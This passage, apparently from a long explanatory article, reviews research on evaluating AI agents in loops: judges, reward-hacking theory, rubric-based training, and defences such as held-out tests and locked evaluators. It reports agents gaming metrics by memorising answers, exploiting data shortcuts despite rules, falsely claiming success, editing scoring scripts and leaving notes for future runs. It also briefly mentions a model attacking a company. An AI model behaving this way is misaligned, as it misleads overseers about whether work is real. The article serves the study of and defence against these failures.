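The judges also had an easier task than an evaluator in a loop, because they had to decide only whether a program cheated, not whether it worked. About 35% of Claude Code's solutions to the clear problems were honest attempts that gave wrong answers. A judge that called these solutions legitimate would be scored as correct in this study, but a loop that treated "legitimate" as "finished" would accept them all.

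The researchers also tried tests that were hidden from the agents. These are cheaper than a judge, but they weren't reliable enough to replace one. Three of Claude Code's programs passed all the hidden tests with a shortcut that doesn't work in general, and a few programs that took no shortcut failed a single hidden test because they were slow or missed an unusual case.

### Does it matter where the evidence is?

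Park and Choi argue that the EvilGenie result is consistent with theirs. A judge can find the evidence of cheating by reading a program that contains copied answers, but no file it can read contains the number of sign-ups. On this account, a good judge is enough when the transcript or the files contain the evidence of success. Otherwise the loop needs a world-state check, which reads the actual outcome instead of the agent's report of it.

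The rule is right that a judge can't reliably report a number it has no access to. But Advani's results, which Park and Choi cite in support of their view, count against the idea that a judge is reliable when it can see the evidence. In the airline and shop tasks, only the agent could change the database, and the transcript shows the tool calls it used to do so. In one version of the test, the judges also had a list of the actions the agent should have taken, which they could have compared with those calls. Yet the best judge scored only 0.632.

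The test setup may partly explain the judges' poor results. Advani shortened each tool result to 300 characters when preparing the runs for the classifiers, and does not specify whether the judges read the shortened version. The judges were also fairly old models, and their standard instructions allowed only a one-line verdict, whereas Gabor and colleagues told their judge to think through its analysis first. A current model with the complete record and room to reason might do much better on the same runs.

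A recent study of robots suggests that an agent can ignore available evidence about whether it has finished. In *RUIBench*, Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra carry out 30 tasks with simulated robot arms, such as building a house of blocks from a picture. Opus 5.5 claimed success in 82.1% of its failed runs and GPT-6 Astra in 70.9%. In most of these cases, the agent had not looked at the scene again before claiming success.

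The researchers then gave only the last camera images, which the agents had already received, to a judge with no memory of the run. The judge recognised 70.2% of Opus 5.5's false claims and 80.9% of GPT-6 Astra's. For GPT-6 Astra, the judge was the same model as the agent. These rates don't account for real successes that the judge would have rejected, so a judge that rejected everything would score 100%. But the results suggest that a fresh look at the final state can correct many of an agent's mistakes without a stronger model.

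Together, these studies support a narrower rule than the one Park and Choi propose. The judge needs both the evidence and a specific question that it can answer from that evidence. "Does the page have exactly three steps?" and "Does this program contain copied answers?" are specific questions. "Did the agent complete the customer's request?" is broader, because the judge has to work out what the request involved, find each relevant call in a long conversation and notice if one is missing. That may be why a complete transcript helped so little on tau2-bench, though nobody has yet tested this explanation by changing only the question.

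Specific questions still have to cover the whole task. Bai and colleagues added a check after every attempt to grasp or place an object. The check agreed with human labels 88.6% of the time, but the robots' success rate didn't improve. An agent can carry out every step as it intended and still fail the task because its plan was wrong.

### Choosing an evaluator

The completion condition largely determines which evaluator is suitable.

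| Completion condition | Suitable evaluator | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The tests pass, or the database contains the refund | A program that reads the result | Someone has to write it for each kind of task |
| A document or page meets a short list of visible requirements | A second model with the complete file and the list | A few seconds per verdict, plus writing the list |
| The agent has made the right changes in an application that has no ready-made test | A judge with tools to open the application and look | Many model calls and a working copy of the application |
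| More people sign up | A measurement of the real outcome | Days or weeks of waiting |
| Thousands of similar requests, too many to check individually | A trained classifier that selects runs for inspection | Labelled examples, and staff to inspect the flagged runs |

When a program can check the result, using one is usually the best way to tell whether the work is finished. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared evaluators on 120 runs in which agents used desktop software. A program that read the application's state agreed with people on 113 runs, while a model that read the record of the run agreed on 95. The model had trouble with mistakes that hardly show on a screen, such as typing two values into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring cells.

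*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) found similar mistakes in judges of phone agents. The judges accepted a screen that only looked like the right one, or overlooked a word such as "cheapest" in the request. They also rejected finished work when the change was invisible, for example when an agent had deleted an item from a database. Such mistakes are a particular concern with Claude Code's evaluator, which reads only the transcript.

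However, a program checks only what its author thought of. The rule-based checker in *trajectory-judge* (2026) caught every fault of four types but none of two other types, which its eight rules didn't cover. In one of the missed types, the agent looked up an order when it should have read the company's policy. A new rule about the sequence of steps caught all 50 faults of this type, but it also flagged 27 of 47 agent runs that the original checker had passed. Agents can often do a job's steps in more than one sequence, so checking the result is generally safer than checking the method.

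If nobody has written a program to check the task, a judge with tools can look for the evidence itself. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) let judges search the web, query a database or open an office document in the state the agent had left it. The judges' average F1 score, which combines the share of their acceptances that were right with the share of real successes they accepted, rose by 0.13, to 0.72. That is still far from reliable. The researchers could afford to test only two fairly cheap models with tools, so a stronger model might do better. The method also requires a copy of the application that the judge can't damage.

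Measuring a real outcome is the slowest option. Park and Choi's simulator responded immediately and without random variation, but real visitors don't. By a common rule of thumb, detecting a rise in the sign-up rate from 3.0% to 3.3% takes more than 50,000 visitors for each version of the page. A website with 2,000 visitors a day would need almost two months to compare two versions. An overnight loop would end long before then, so its goal should be to prepare a few versions that meet visible requirements. The owner can choose between them once the test results are available.

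An evaluator that requires a measured gain would also reject useful work that isn't meant to change the metric, such as tidying the code. Park and Choi suggest applying such a strict rule only after the metric has been flat for some time.

For most long jobs, running the evaluator takes little time compared with the work it checks. A judge's verdict takes about four seconds, and the average run in Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench took 89 minutes. Even ten separate questions to a judge would add less than 1% to that time. Deciding what to ask the judge takes a person longer than running it.

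## What happens when an agent pursues the score instead of the result?

An evaluator's occasional mistakes matter more when an agent keeps trying until the evaluator approves. Suppose an evaluator wrongly passes 5% of bad valuations, and its mistakes are independent. Even without intending to cheat, an agent that keeps submitting bad valuations has more than a 50% chance of getting one accepted within 14 attempts.

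Reward hacking means raising the measured score without achieving the intended result, or while harming it. Human institutions do it too. Some universities have rejected their best-qualified applicants, who would probably have gone elsewhere, to appear more selective and improve their ratings.

### When is a proxy safe to pursue?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. They compare two reward functions, the true one and a proxy for it. A policy, written π, is an agent's rule for choosing actions, and J(π) is the total reward that the policy earns on average. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

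J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

In words, switching from π to π′ raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable, and an agent can raise it by any amount without lowering the true reward.

Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. The owner rewards it only for the attic. This proxy reward ranks cleaning the attic (1 point) above cleaning the other two rooms (0 points), although the owner would prefer two clean rooms to one. If the owner rewards both the attic and the bedroom, the proxy can tie a worse result with a better one, but it never ranks the worse one higher.

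That holds only while the robot picks a fixed set of rooms. Suppose it can also act at random, and it cleans both the attic and the kitchen 90% of the time and nothing the other 10%. It earns 0.9 on the proxy and 1.8 in true reward. Always cleaning only the attic earns 1 on both, so the worse policy scores higher on the proxy.

The same trick works for almost any proxy. Suppose a policy gets the same proxy score as a 60% chance of the best policy and a 40% chance of the worst, but its true reward equals that of an 80% chance of the best and a 20% chance of the worst. A 70% chance of the best and a 30% chance of the worst then beats that policy on the proxy but has a lower true reward. This can be avoided only if the two measures agree on the value of every policy relative to the best and worst. Skalse and colleagues proved that when an agent may use any random policy, an unhackable proxy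 must rank all policies exactly as the true reward does, unless one of the two gives every policy the same score. Limiting the agent to policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy doesn't remove the problem. If the agent has a finite list of policies, some useful unhackable proxy always exists, but finding it requires knowing a good deal about the true reward.

The definition is very strict, because one conflicting pair is enough and the agent may never come across it. For example, a dishwashing score would rank solving climate change badly, but that does no harm because a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to do that. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw et al., 2024) uses a more forgiving test. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under some ordinary way of behaving, such as typical human driving. Reward hacking occurs when optimising that proxy leaves the true reward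 lower than it was under the ordinary behaviour. A developer can apply this test by checking whether the work was better before the agent started improving its score.

### Three faults behind a misleading score

A high score can be misleading because the grader misapplied a criterion, for example by accepting "analysts expect" when the rubric for a company valuation requires a source for the growth rate. The grader may also apply every criterion correctly while the rubric omits something that matters, such as a penalty for invented figures. Or the agent may be able to influence the measurement, for example by editing the tests for its login code.

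A better grader fixes only mistakes in applying the criteria. If the rubric is incomplete, the grader will apply it more faithfully but won't fill the gaps, and its verdict is unreliable if the agent can change it. Researchers often call interference with the measurement "reward tampering". Skalse and colleagues treat it as a kind of reward hacking, since a complete reward function could in principle penalise the interference too.

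### When training raises the rubric score

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured grader mistakes separately from gaps in the rubric. They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. The model wrote several answers to each question, a grader scored them with a weighted average of the rubric's criteria, and training made the higher-scoring answers more likely.

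The study compared two graders against a panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) that was not used in training. GPT-4o-mini, which is cheap to run, agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with it on 92% of both.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the grader had newly begun to credit and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel members rejected.

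| Grader used in training | Medical | Science |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weaker grader, most of the apparent progress was false. Nobody could have detected this from the grader's own scores, because they kept rising.

Both graders made the same kinds of mistake, but the weaker one made about seven times as many. In 36% of these mistakes, the grader accepted an answer that met only some of a criterion's requirements. In 35%, it credited something the answer only implied or didn't support as required. In the rest, it accepted a related idea or a general mention of the topic. These mistakes are a good reason to split compound criteria such as "explicitly stated and reasonable".

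The panel also compared the original, untrained model with the medical model trained using GPT-OSS-120B, the better grader. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. They also rated five qualities on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Quality | Change after training |
| --- | --- |
| Completeness | +1.07 |
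| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The rubrics probably caused much of this. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a kind of formatting. Under 9% depended on whether claims were true or on leaving something out. Listing the facts an answer should contain is much easier than listing all the ways it could be padded or subtly wrong. During training the answers grew longer and made more claims, including more false ones.

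The better grader still reduced the fall in overall medical quality from 2.26 points to 0.95, and the fall in science from 1.65 to 0.31, in the comparison across all four training runs. The medical model trained with it also kept improving on HealthBench, a separate set of medical questions, whereas the model trained with the weaker grader peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain. But HealthBench also uses rubrics, and about three-quarters of their weight goes to things an answer includes, so its scores could easily fail to show the same decline.

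This evidence is limited because all the judges were models, each configuration had only one training run, and the link between the rubrics' contents and the decline is a correlation. The effect may be smaller in an overnight loop, which revises one piece of work without retraining the model. But it could still occur, which may be why Rajasekaran often preferred a website from the middle of a run to the last one. A simple precaution is to have a judge without access to the rubric compare the final version with an early one.

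Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to detect, without a panel, when training has stopped helping. They put the rubric in the model's prompt, let it answer, and calculated how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. As the model learns what the rubric requires, the likelihoods with and without the rubric should converge. In every run, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the weaker grader's score kept rising to the end.

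### Repairing the rubric

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to make the rubric harder to exploit by removing a random share of its criteria at each training step before calculating the reward. A tidy list of bullet points might satisfy "well organised" whatever it contains, but it earns nothing for that on steps when the criterion is missing. Their program scores all answers to a question on the same remaining criteria, so the scores are still comparable.

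The researchers trained models with up to 8 billion parameters, using GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that costs about 20 times as much, graded the models' answers to questions outside the training data. Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter model's medical score from Claude Sonnet 4.6 peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while its score from GPT-4o-mini rose to 72%.

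Dropping some of the rubric's criteria slowed the decline. With about half of them removed, the average score late in training was 30.1% on medical questions and 57.4% on science, compared with 28.2% and 50.4% without dropout. Removing 30–50% of the criteria worked best, while removing 60% was worse than removing none. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the answers also did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged.

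Dropping similar criteria together helped further. If a rubric contains three versions of one requirement, dropping each independently with a probability of 50% removes all three only 12.5% of the time, while dropping them as a block removes all three half the time.

Dropout helps, but stopping training at the right moment would have helped more. The science model trained without dropout peaked at 67.5%, about 10 points above the dropout model's average late in training. Finding that peak requires a stronger judge, but the judge only has to check the model occasionally.

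*Rubric Armor*, by another team of Yang and colleagues, repairs the rubric before training begins by having a model search for bad answers that get full marks. The model has to write out these answers. When it only described possible weaknesses, most of the improvement in picking the better of two answers disappeared. The full method added few criteria, raising the average from 4.4 to 4.7 per rubric on one set of questions.

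The team then trained three small models with the repaired rubrics and compared them with models trained with rubrics from four other methods. *Rubric Armor* had the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, including all those that adjusted for length or style. This suggests that it reduced padding, but the team did not track whether scores and quality diverged during training.

### The same agents with an open and a closed metric

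An agent working in a loop is still selected for its score, even though the model doesn't change. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of autoresearch, a loop that keeps a change if it scores better, on a real app that checks people's memorisation of the Quran. An agent had to write a program that identifies the verses in an error-filled speech transcript and divides the text between them. The score added up three kinds of error, so lower was better, and an empty program scored 2.0.

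Claude Code, using Claude Opus 4.8, and Codex, using GPT-5.5, each made three runs of up to an hour or 30 experiments. In the first study, the loop scored each program on the same 258 recordings the agent was working with. When a program got a verse wrong, the error report included the right answer.

Both agents invented much the same general method. Claude then stopped after 12 or 13 experiments with an average score of 0.078. Codex continued and reached 0.007, partly by writing the answers to individual recordings into its programs. Its three final programs contained 39, 19 and 41 fixed verse numbers, while Claude's contained none. The instructions didn't forbid this, and their rule to prefer the simpler of two equally good solutions didn't apply, because memorised answers improve the score.

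The researchers changed four things for the second study. They withheld 107 recordings from the agents, removed the right answers from the error reports, told both agents about the hidden recordings, and gave each run an isolated copy of the project. The fixed verse numbers disappeared from Codex's programs. In their conclusion, the researchers credit "one paragraph of disclosure", but they are more careful in the discussion, because the experiment can't separate the effects of the four changes. Removing the answers from the reports would alone make memorisation difficult, whatever the agents knew about the hidden recordings.

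Codex's programs identified and divided verses in the hidden recordings better than Claude's, with an average error of 0.085 against 0.121, although the researchers had expected them to do badly. Codex's extra tuning on the visible recordings was largely wasted, but it did no harm. However, one of its programs mistook ordinary speech for a recitation. Because the hidden set had only two recordings of ordinary speech, this mistake added 0.5 to that run's score, where lower is better, and put Codex behind Claude on the overall average.

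The best program had a total error of 0.079 on the hidden recordings, compared with 0.760 for the hand-built software it has since replaced in the app. The researchers chose the program using those same recordings, so the figure makes it look slightly better than it is. An agent that exploits a bad metric may therefore also do the best work under a good one. With three runs per agent on one task, the study can't establish how either product behaves in general.

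The isolation was necessary because agents used information that nobody had meant to give them. A Codex run read another run's unfinished solution through the project's shared version history, and Claude twice saved notes for "future runs" in its long-term memory. The researchers discarded the contaminated attempts from the second study and started again.

### Telling agents not to take shortcuts

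The obvious remedy is to forbid the shortcut. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three artificial prediction tasks. In the first, many rows of data come from the same source, such as one person or device. An agent can do well on the visible test by looking up each source's past results, but this doesn't help on a hidden test with new sources. In the second, the training data contains near-copies of the test rows. In the third, the answers are random coin flips, so an honest agent can only report that there is nothing to learn.

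Seven agents each made 180 attempts at the tasks, half of them with an added rule warning against leaks, duplicates and overlapping sources. Model judges decided whether each final program had relied on a shortcut.

| Agent | Hacking without the rule | Hacking with the rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.9% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.8% | 62.8% |
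| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.1% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.2% | 37.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.1% | 59.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.5% | 21.1% |
| All | 60.2% | 54.0% |

The rule helped GPT-5.4 a lot and the other models little or not at all. Kimi's rate is low partly because over half its runs recorded no experiments. Asking agents to judge the validity of each experiment as they logged it made no difference (56.3% with the request, 55.6% without).

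The figures without the rule probably exaggerate how much the agents were cheating. Their basic instructions were to get the lowest error on the visible test and never to stop. Looking up a source's past results uses only the training data, and it is a good method if the same people or devices will appear again. Prasad and colleagues counted it as hacking because it failed on new people or devices, but the basic instructions did not mention those, so the goal was as much at fault as the agent.

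The runs with the rule are harder to excuse because the rule named the shortcuts. In the hacking runs, most agents also showed they had noticed the shortcut, often presenting it as a successful strategy. DeepSeek did that in 77.9% of its hacking runs and questioned whether the method was valid in only 1.1%. On the coin-flip task, agents often read the test answers and used them to compare programs, which the basic instructions forbade. The judges counted this as hacking only if the final program depended on it, so the 16.3% rate for that task understates how often agents broke the rules.

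More specific rules may work better. In a small preliminary experiment, an agent had to train a language model for a benchmark. The original instructions banned particular cheats, such as training on the test data, and none of four runs cheated. When the researchers removed four of those bans, four of five runs cheated. This is weak evidence because the runs differed in length and in the model they trained, but it is consistent with Anthropic's finding that an explicit prohibition stopped Claude Opus 4.7 from attacking a real company.

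### Longer programs, larger gaps

When an agent writes more code than anyone will read, the tests may be the only check on it. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 programs to build, from a data-format reader of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could run visible tests, which mostly checked one feature at a time. Hidden tests combined the features as a real user would, in ways the specification already required. For a database, the visible tests might check joining two tables and grouping results separately, while a hidden test requires both in one query.

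The measure is a gap, the share of visible tests passed minus the share of hidden tests passed. Nearly every agent ended up passing almost all the visible tests, but the gaps varied widely. The 90th percentile of the gap, above which the worst tenth of runs fall, grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size. On that trend, it would be about 50 points higher for the kernel than for the data-format reader. The largest gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000. Size predicts the gap only loosely, though (R² = 0.21), because some large programs divide neatly into independent parts.

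Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which seems too broad because deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent had built features that worked separately but not together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones because its grouping code couldn't use the columns its joining code produced. An honest programmer under pressure to pass the visible tests might well make the same serious mistake. The gap also includes combinations of features that are hard to get right.

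A loop can reward cheating even when the agent has also done honest work. In the clearest exploit, Codex had to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form that a computer can run. One attempt was a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Another was a table of memorised outputs that passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The loop kept the table because it had access only to the visible score.

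More attempts didn't reliably close the gap, and sometimes widened it. When the researchers added visible tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on a database task, but it grew by 25 points on the compiler and hardly changed on several other tasks. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but none eliminated them. The newest models in the study are from early 2026, so current ones may do better.

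### A line of agents that hacked less

In one experiment, an agent that rewrote its own harness to get higher scores became worse at cheating, contrary to what one might reasonably expect. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how a research agent proposed 99 rewrites of the software that controlled its searches, memory and prompts. Over eight days, the system kept seven of them.

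The researchers then tested versions of the agent on speeding up small pieces of code that run on graphics chips, a kind of work that had played no part in choosing the rewrites. The agent saw only how fast each piece ran by itself. A result counted as reward hacking if the agent claimed a speed-up of more than 2%, but less than half of it remained when the code ran inside a real training program, or the code crashed there.

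The rate was 55% for the starting agent, 39% for the version from step 47 and 32% for the version from step 85. An agent the company's engineers had developed over two years also had a rate of 39%. With only 38 test cases, the drop from 55% to 32% is about nine cases. The test also counts unintentional failures, such as code that happens to suit only the conditions of the speed test.

The model, Gemini 3 Flash, was the same throughout, so changes to the harness alone probably made the difference, though Srikanth and colleagues could not identify which ones. The most likely explanation is that the system chose rewrites in a way that didn't reward gaming the score. Each agent saw one score while it worked, but the system kept or discarded the agent based on results on hidden data, so an agent gained nothing by only inflating the visible score. The last version also added a line to its own prompts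 to remind the model that a hidden test would follow and that general solutions were better. Another new safeguard, meant to avoid choosing a score that was high by luck, changed no choices when the researchers replayed it on other tasks.

The same agent found that the hidden scoring script for one task crashed whenever a single test case failed, and it patched the script. The repair was helpful, but it showed that the agent could affect its own scoring. If the evaluator had been locked, the agent would have had to report the fault instead.

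### Defences that belong in the specification

These experiments measured some defences much better than others.

| Defence | Measured effect |
| --- | --- |
| A general rule against invalid shortcuts | Hacking fell from 60.2% to 54.0% of runs |
| Asking the agent to judge the validity of each experiment | None |
| Bans on particular cheats | No cheating in 4 runs with them, and cheating in 4 of 5 without |
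| Visible tests that combine features | Gap fell by 26 points on one task, grew by 25 on another and barely moved on several |
| Hidden data, answers removed from feedback, disclosure and isolation, all together | Memorised answers in Codex's programs fell from 19–41 to none |
| A locked evaluator | No comparison with an unlocked one |

Locking the evaluator is still essential, because an agent that can edit its own tests can give itself any score. Prasad and colleagues cite a benchmark in which agents interfered with the evaluator in about half the episodes. But a lock doesn't stop agents from exploiting the data they can see, as they did in the recitation study and in *BAITBENCH*, where they weren't allowed to change the evaluator. The harness should enforce the lock with file permissions and keep the hidden data where the agent can't read it.

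A held-out check is the best-supported defence against memorisation. The developer sets aside some realistic cases before the run, and a separate program scores the finished work on them. For the checkout goal, these could be 200 customers' baskets that the agent never sees. If latency is 118 ms on the visible baskets and 119 ms on the hidden ones, the improvement is probably real, but 170 ms on the hidden ones would mean the agent has tuned the code to the benchmark.

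The hidden cases lose their value if the loop uses them too often. A loop that checks them after every turn and continues until they pass is also selecting for work that passes those cases, even if the agent never reads them. People have climbed public leaderboards by repeatedly submitting guesses against the same hidden answers. It is safer to run the check once at the end, or at a few planned points, and to replace the cases after a failure. The set also needs enough examples of any rare case that matters, or one mistake will dominate the score, as it did with the two recordings of ordinary speech.

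A bad program can pass even a well-chosen set of hidden tests, as happened in Gabor and colleagues' experiment. Checking the finished code for hard-coded answers takes little time, and in the recitation study a simple script could count them.

A rule about validity takes only one sentence, so it is worth including despite its small average effect. It should specify where the result has to work, because the *BAITBENCH* instructions left that out. For the checkout, a developer could write: "The improvement must hold for baskets you have not seen, and we will test it on some. Do not change the benchmark or write code that recognises particular baskets. If you can't improve a case by a general method, list it as unsolved."

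The last sentence gives the agent an acceptable alternative to cheating. In the recitation study, Claude refused to write special cases and listed the remaining failures as unwinnable. Both Claude and Codex put the same recording on their lists and suspected that its label was wrong. The researchers confirmed this and corrected the data.

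## How can an agent judge what a task, or more work on it, is worth?

A checkout that stays fast on baskets the agent has never seen is a real improvement, but it may not be worth much if customers are leaving because delivery is too expensive. The agent could not learn this from test results, so whoever wants the work has to write such facts down.

### What a specification should say about value

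How much effort a valuation of Costco deserves depends first on who will use it. A student preparing for an interview needs a plausible valuation by evening, while an investment committee needs every figure traced to a company filing. An agent working in a loop with only the rubric would put the same effort into both.

The specification should also indicate how serious an error would be, since a mislabelled chart usually matters far less than a wrong figure sent to shareholders. Some products already make a rough distinction like this. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, when the model asks a question in Codex and gets no reply, it proceeds on sensible assumptions where appropriate but waits if the decision has serious consequences. To do this, the model must be able to tell which decisions are serious.

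Finally, the agent needs to know what further improvement is worth. Some work stops gaining value at a certain point. Once a report is correct and ready for the 9 a.m. meeting, for example, more charts add nothing. Other work keeps gaining value, as when an agent reduces the cost of running a data centre and each further $1,000 saved is worth as much as the last. "Keep improving it" is a reasonable instruction only for this second kind of work.

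### A stopping rule

With these facts, a loop can use a simple rule: continue while the expected gain in value exceeds the cost of the next attempt. If V is the value of a correct result, p is the chance that the current result is correct, p′ is the chance after one more attempt and c is the cost of that attempt, the loop should continue when

(p′ − p) × V > c

Suppose a correct valuation saves an analyst a day's work, worth $400, and each attempt costs $6. If another attempt would raise the chance of a correct result from 0.80 to 0.86, the expected gain is 0.06 × $400 = $24, so the agent should make it. If the next attempt would raise the chance only from 0.86 to 0.87, the expected gain is $4, which is less than the $6 cost, so the agent should stop. An attempt is worth making only if it raises the chance of a correct result by at least 1.5 percentage points.

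The broom in *Fantasia* never stopped because its utility function had no c. A fixed threshold such as "95% sure" does stop, but it would keep this agent working past 0.87 whatever the price. The rule's answer changes with the circumstances:

| Circumstances | From 0.80 to 0.86 | From 0.86 to 0.87 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct result worth $400, attempt costs $6 | Gains $24, continue | Gains $4, stop |
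| Correct result worth $800 | Gains $48, continue | Gains $8, continue |
| Wrong result also does $600 of damage | Gains $60, continue | Gains $10, continue |
| A person also spends $20 of time reviewing each attempt | Gains $24 but costs $26, stop | Gains $4 but costs $26, stop |

In the third row, the gain is (p′ − p) × (V + L), where L is the damage from a wrong result, because a correct result both earns V and avoids L. The damage also affects whether the agent should deliver anything. If a wrong valuation would cost $4,000, delivering one that is 87% likely to be correct loses $172 on average (0.87 × $400 − 0.13 × $4,000 = −$172). The agent should then make further attempts if they help, and otherwise give the valuation to a person to check.

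The rule considers only the next attempt, so it can make an agent stop too early. Reorganising a program may not fix anything alone, but if it lets the following attempt add 10 points, the two attempts together gain $40 and cost $12. The image-recognition agent that Safdar and Saadeldin followed got stuck for a similar reason. It is safer to apply the rule to a short plan as well as to the next step.

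### Two older theories

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald worked out a general version of this rule in *Principles of Metareasoning* (1991). They treated each computation as an action. Its value is the expected improvement in what the agent ends up doing, minus whatever is lost by taking the time to do it.

A computation is therefore worthless if it can't change what the agent does, however much it reveals. If a checkout benchmark gives 60 ms against a limit of 120 ms, and another run could move the estimate by only 5 ms, the agent would stop either way and should skip the run. If the benchmark gave 118 ms, the same run could change the decision. Russell and Wefald also recognised that working out the exact value of a computation can take more work than the computation itself, so their practical methods mostly used one-step lookahead.

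The economist Martin Weitzman had solved a related problem in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979). A searcher faces several closed boxes, each with an uncertain prize and a fee for opening it, and may keep only the best prize found. Weitzman gives each box a reservation value z, which is the prize in hand at which opening the box would exactly break even:

c = expected value of max(X − z, 0)

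Here X is the prize in the box and c is the fee for opening it. The best strategy is to open boxes in descending order of z and stop once the best prize found so far is at least as large as the z of every unopened box.

Suppose an agent can try a safe fix or a rewrite, for $6 each. The safe fix has a 60% chance of producing something worth $200, and the rewrite has a 10% chance of producing something worth $400. Otherwise, each produces nothing. For the safe fix, 0.6 × (200 − z) = 6, so z is $190. For the rewrite, 0.1 × (400 − z) = 6, so z is $340. The agent should try the rewrite first, even though its average prize is $40, compared with $120 for the safe fix.

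The order makes a difference of only about 60 cents here, and the stopping rule matters more. An agent that has tried the safe fix and has $200 in hand should still try the rewrite, because the rewrite costs $6 and a 10% chance of another $200 is worth $20. Stopping at the first good answer would give up $14 on average.

Weitzman assumed that the boxes are independent and that the searcher knows the odds. Neither assumption quite holds for an agent. For example, if the safe fix fails because the agent has misunderstood the bug, the rewrite will probably fail too.

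### What the agent has to guess

The harness can record how many tokens each attempt uses, but not how much of someone's time it takes. The person who wants the work can give at least a rough value for it, which is often enough. In the example, continuing from 0.80 is right whether the valuation is worth $200 or $800, and only the decision at 0.86 requires an accurate figure.

The probabilities are harder to estimate. An agent's own estimate of p will often be too high, since agents often falsely claim success, and predicting the effect of another attempt is harder still. The best source is probably a record of similar jobs. If people check 100 earlier valuations and find that 80 were correct after one attempt, 86 after two and 87 after three, the loop can use those rates instead of the model's own estimates.

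There is some evidence that models take a drawback into account when told about it. When Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the user was very busy, it asked fewer questions and gained about 40% more from each, which suggests it mostly dropped the less useful ones. The test only covered interruptions, so it doesn't show whether a model would stop at the right point in a long job.

Agents' spending on long jobs bears little relation to what they achieve. Li and colleagues broke down the results of Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench by cost. GPT-5.4 was the most expensive model, at about $26 per attempt, and solved one of the 46 tasks, or nearly $1,200 per solved task. Grok 4.5 cost about $11 per attempt and solved 13, or about $39 per solved task. The real costs may be lower because the estimates ignore discounts for text that a model has already processed. Attempts that ran out of time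 had earned on average 10% to 35% of the available credit, depending on the model. The benchmark doesn't assign a value to a solution, so it can't show whether the agents would have given up sooner if they had known what one was worth. A better test would give agents the same task with different stated values and costs, and measure whether they change how long they work.

Until there is better evidence, the harness should do the arithmetic. For the valuation, someone could write: "The investment committee will use this on Thursday. A correct version saves us about $400. A wrong figure would cost far more, so mark anything you could not trace to a filing. Once the required criteria are met, continue only to fix a specific error, and stop once you have spent $60."

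### Passing the tests and being worth merging

The p in the rule must be the chance that the result is useful, which can be much lower than the chance that it passes its tests. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, has compared these two chances for software.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) uses SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems with tests. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 changes that AI agents had written for three projects. Most of these changes had passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes that people had written and the projects had accepted years earlier. They did not know whether a person or an agent had written each change.

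The maintainers accepted 68% of the human changes, so METR counted that rate as 100% and scaled the agents' results to match. Even after this adjustment, the agents' acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points below their test score, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half the changes that passed the tests. Some of the rejected changes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, and others broke something else or didn't fix the problem. METR also found that acceptance was improving more slowly than test scores, but that difference disappears when the comparison includes only the best model at each date.

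These figures probably exaggerate the problem for a good loop. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, while a human programmer would revise the change after a review. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is now more than a year old. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the faults. But a loop that stops when the tests pass never gets feedback from a review, so the result is still a good reason not to rely on tests alone.

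A rejected change can still save time. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests in 38% of its attempts at 18 programming tasks. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its changes and judged none ready to merge. The four that had passed the tests all lacked adequate tests of their own, and most lacked proper documentation. METR estimated that fixing those four would take 26 minutes on average, while the original tasks had taken people 1.3 hours. On those rough figures, starting from one of the four changes might save about 50 minutes, less the time spent reading it.

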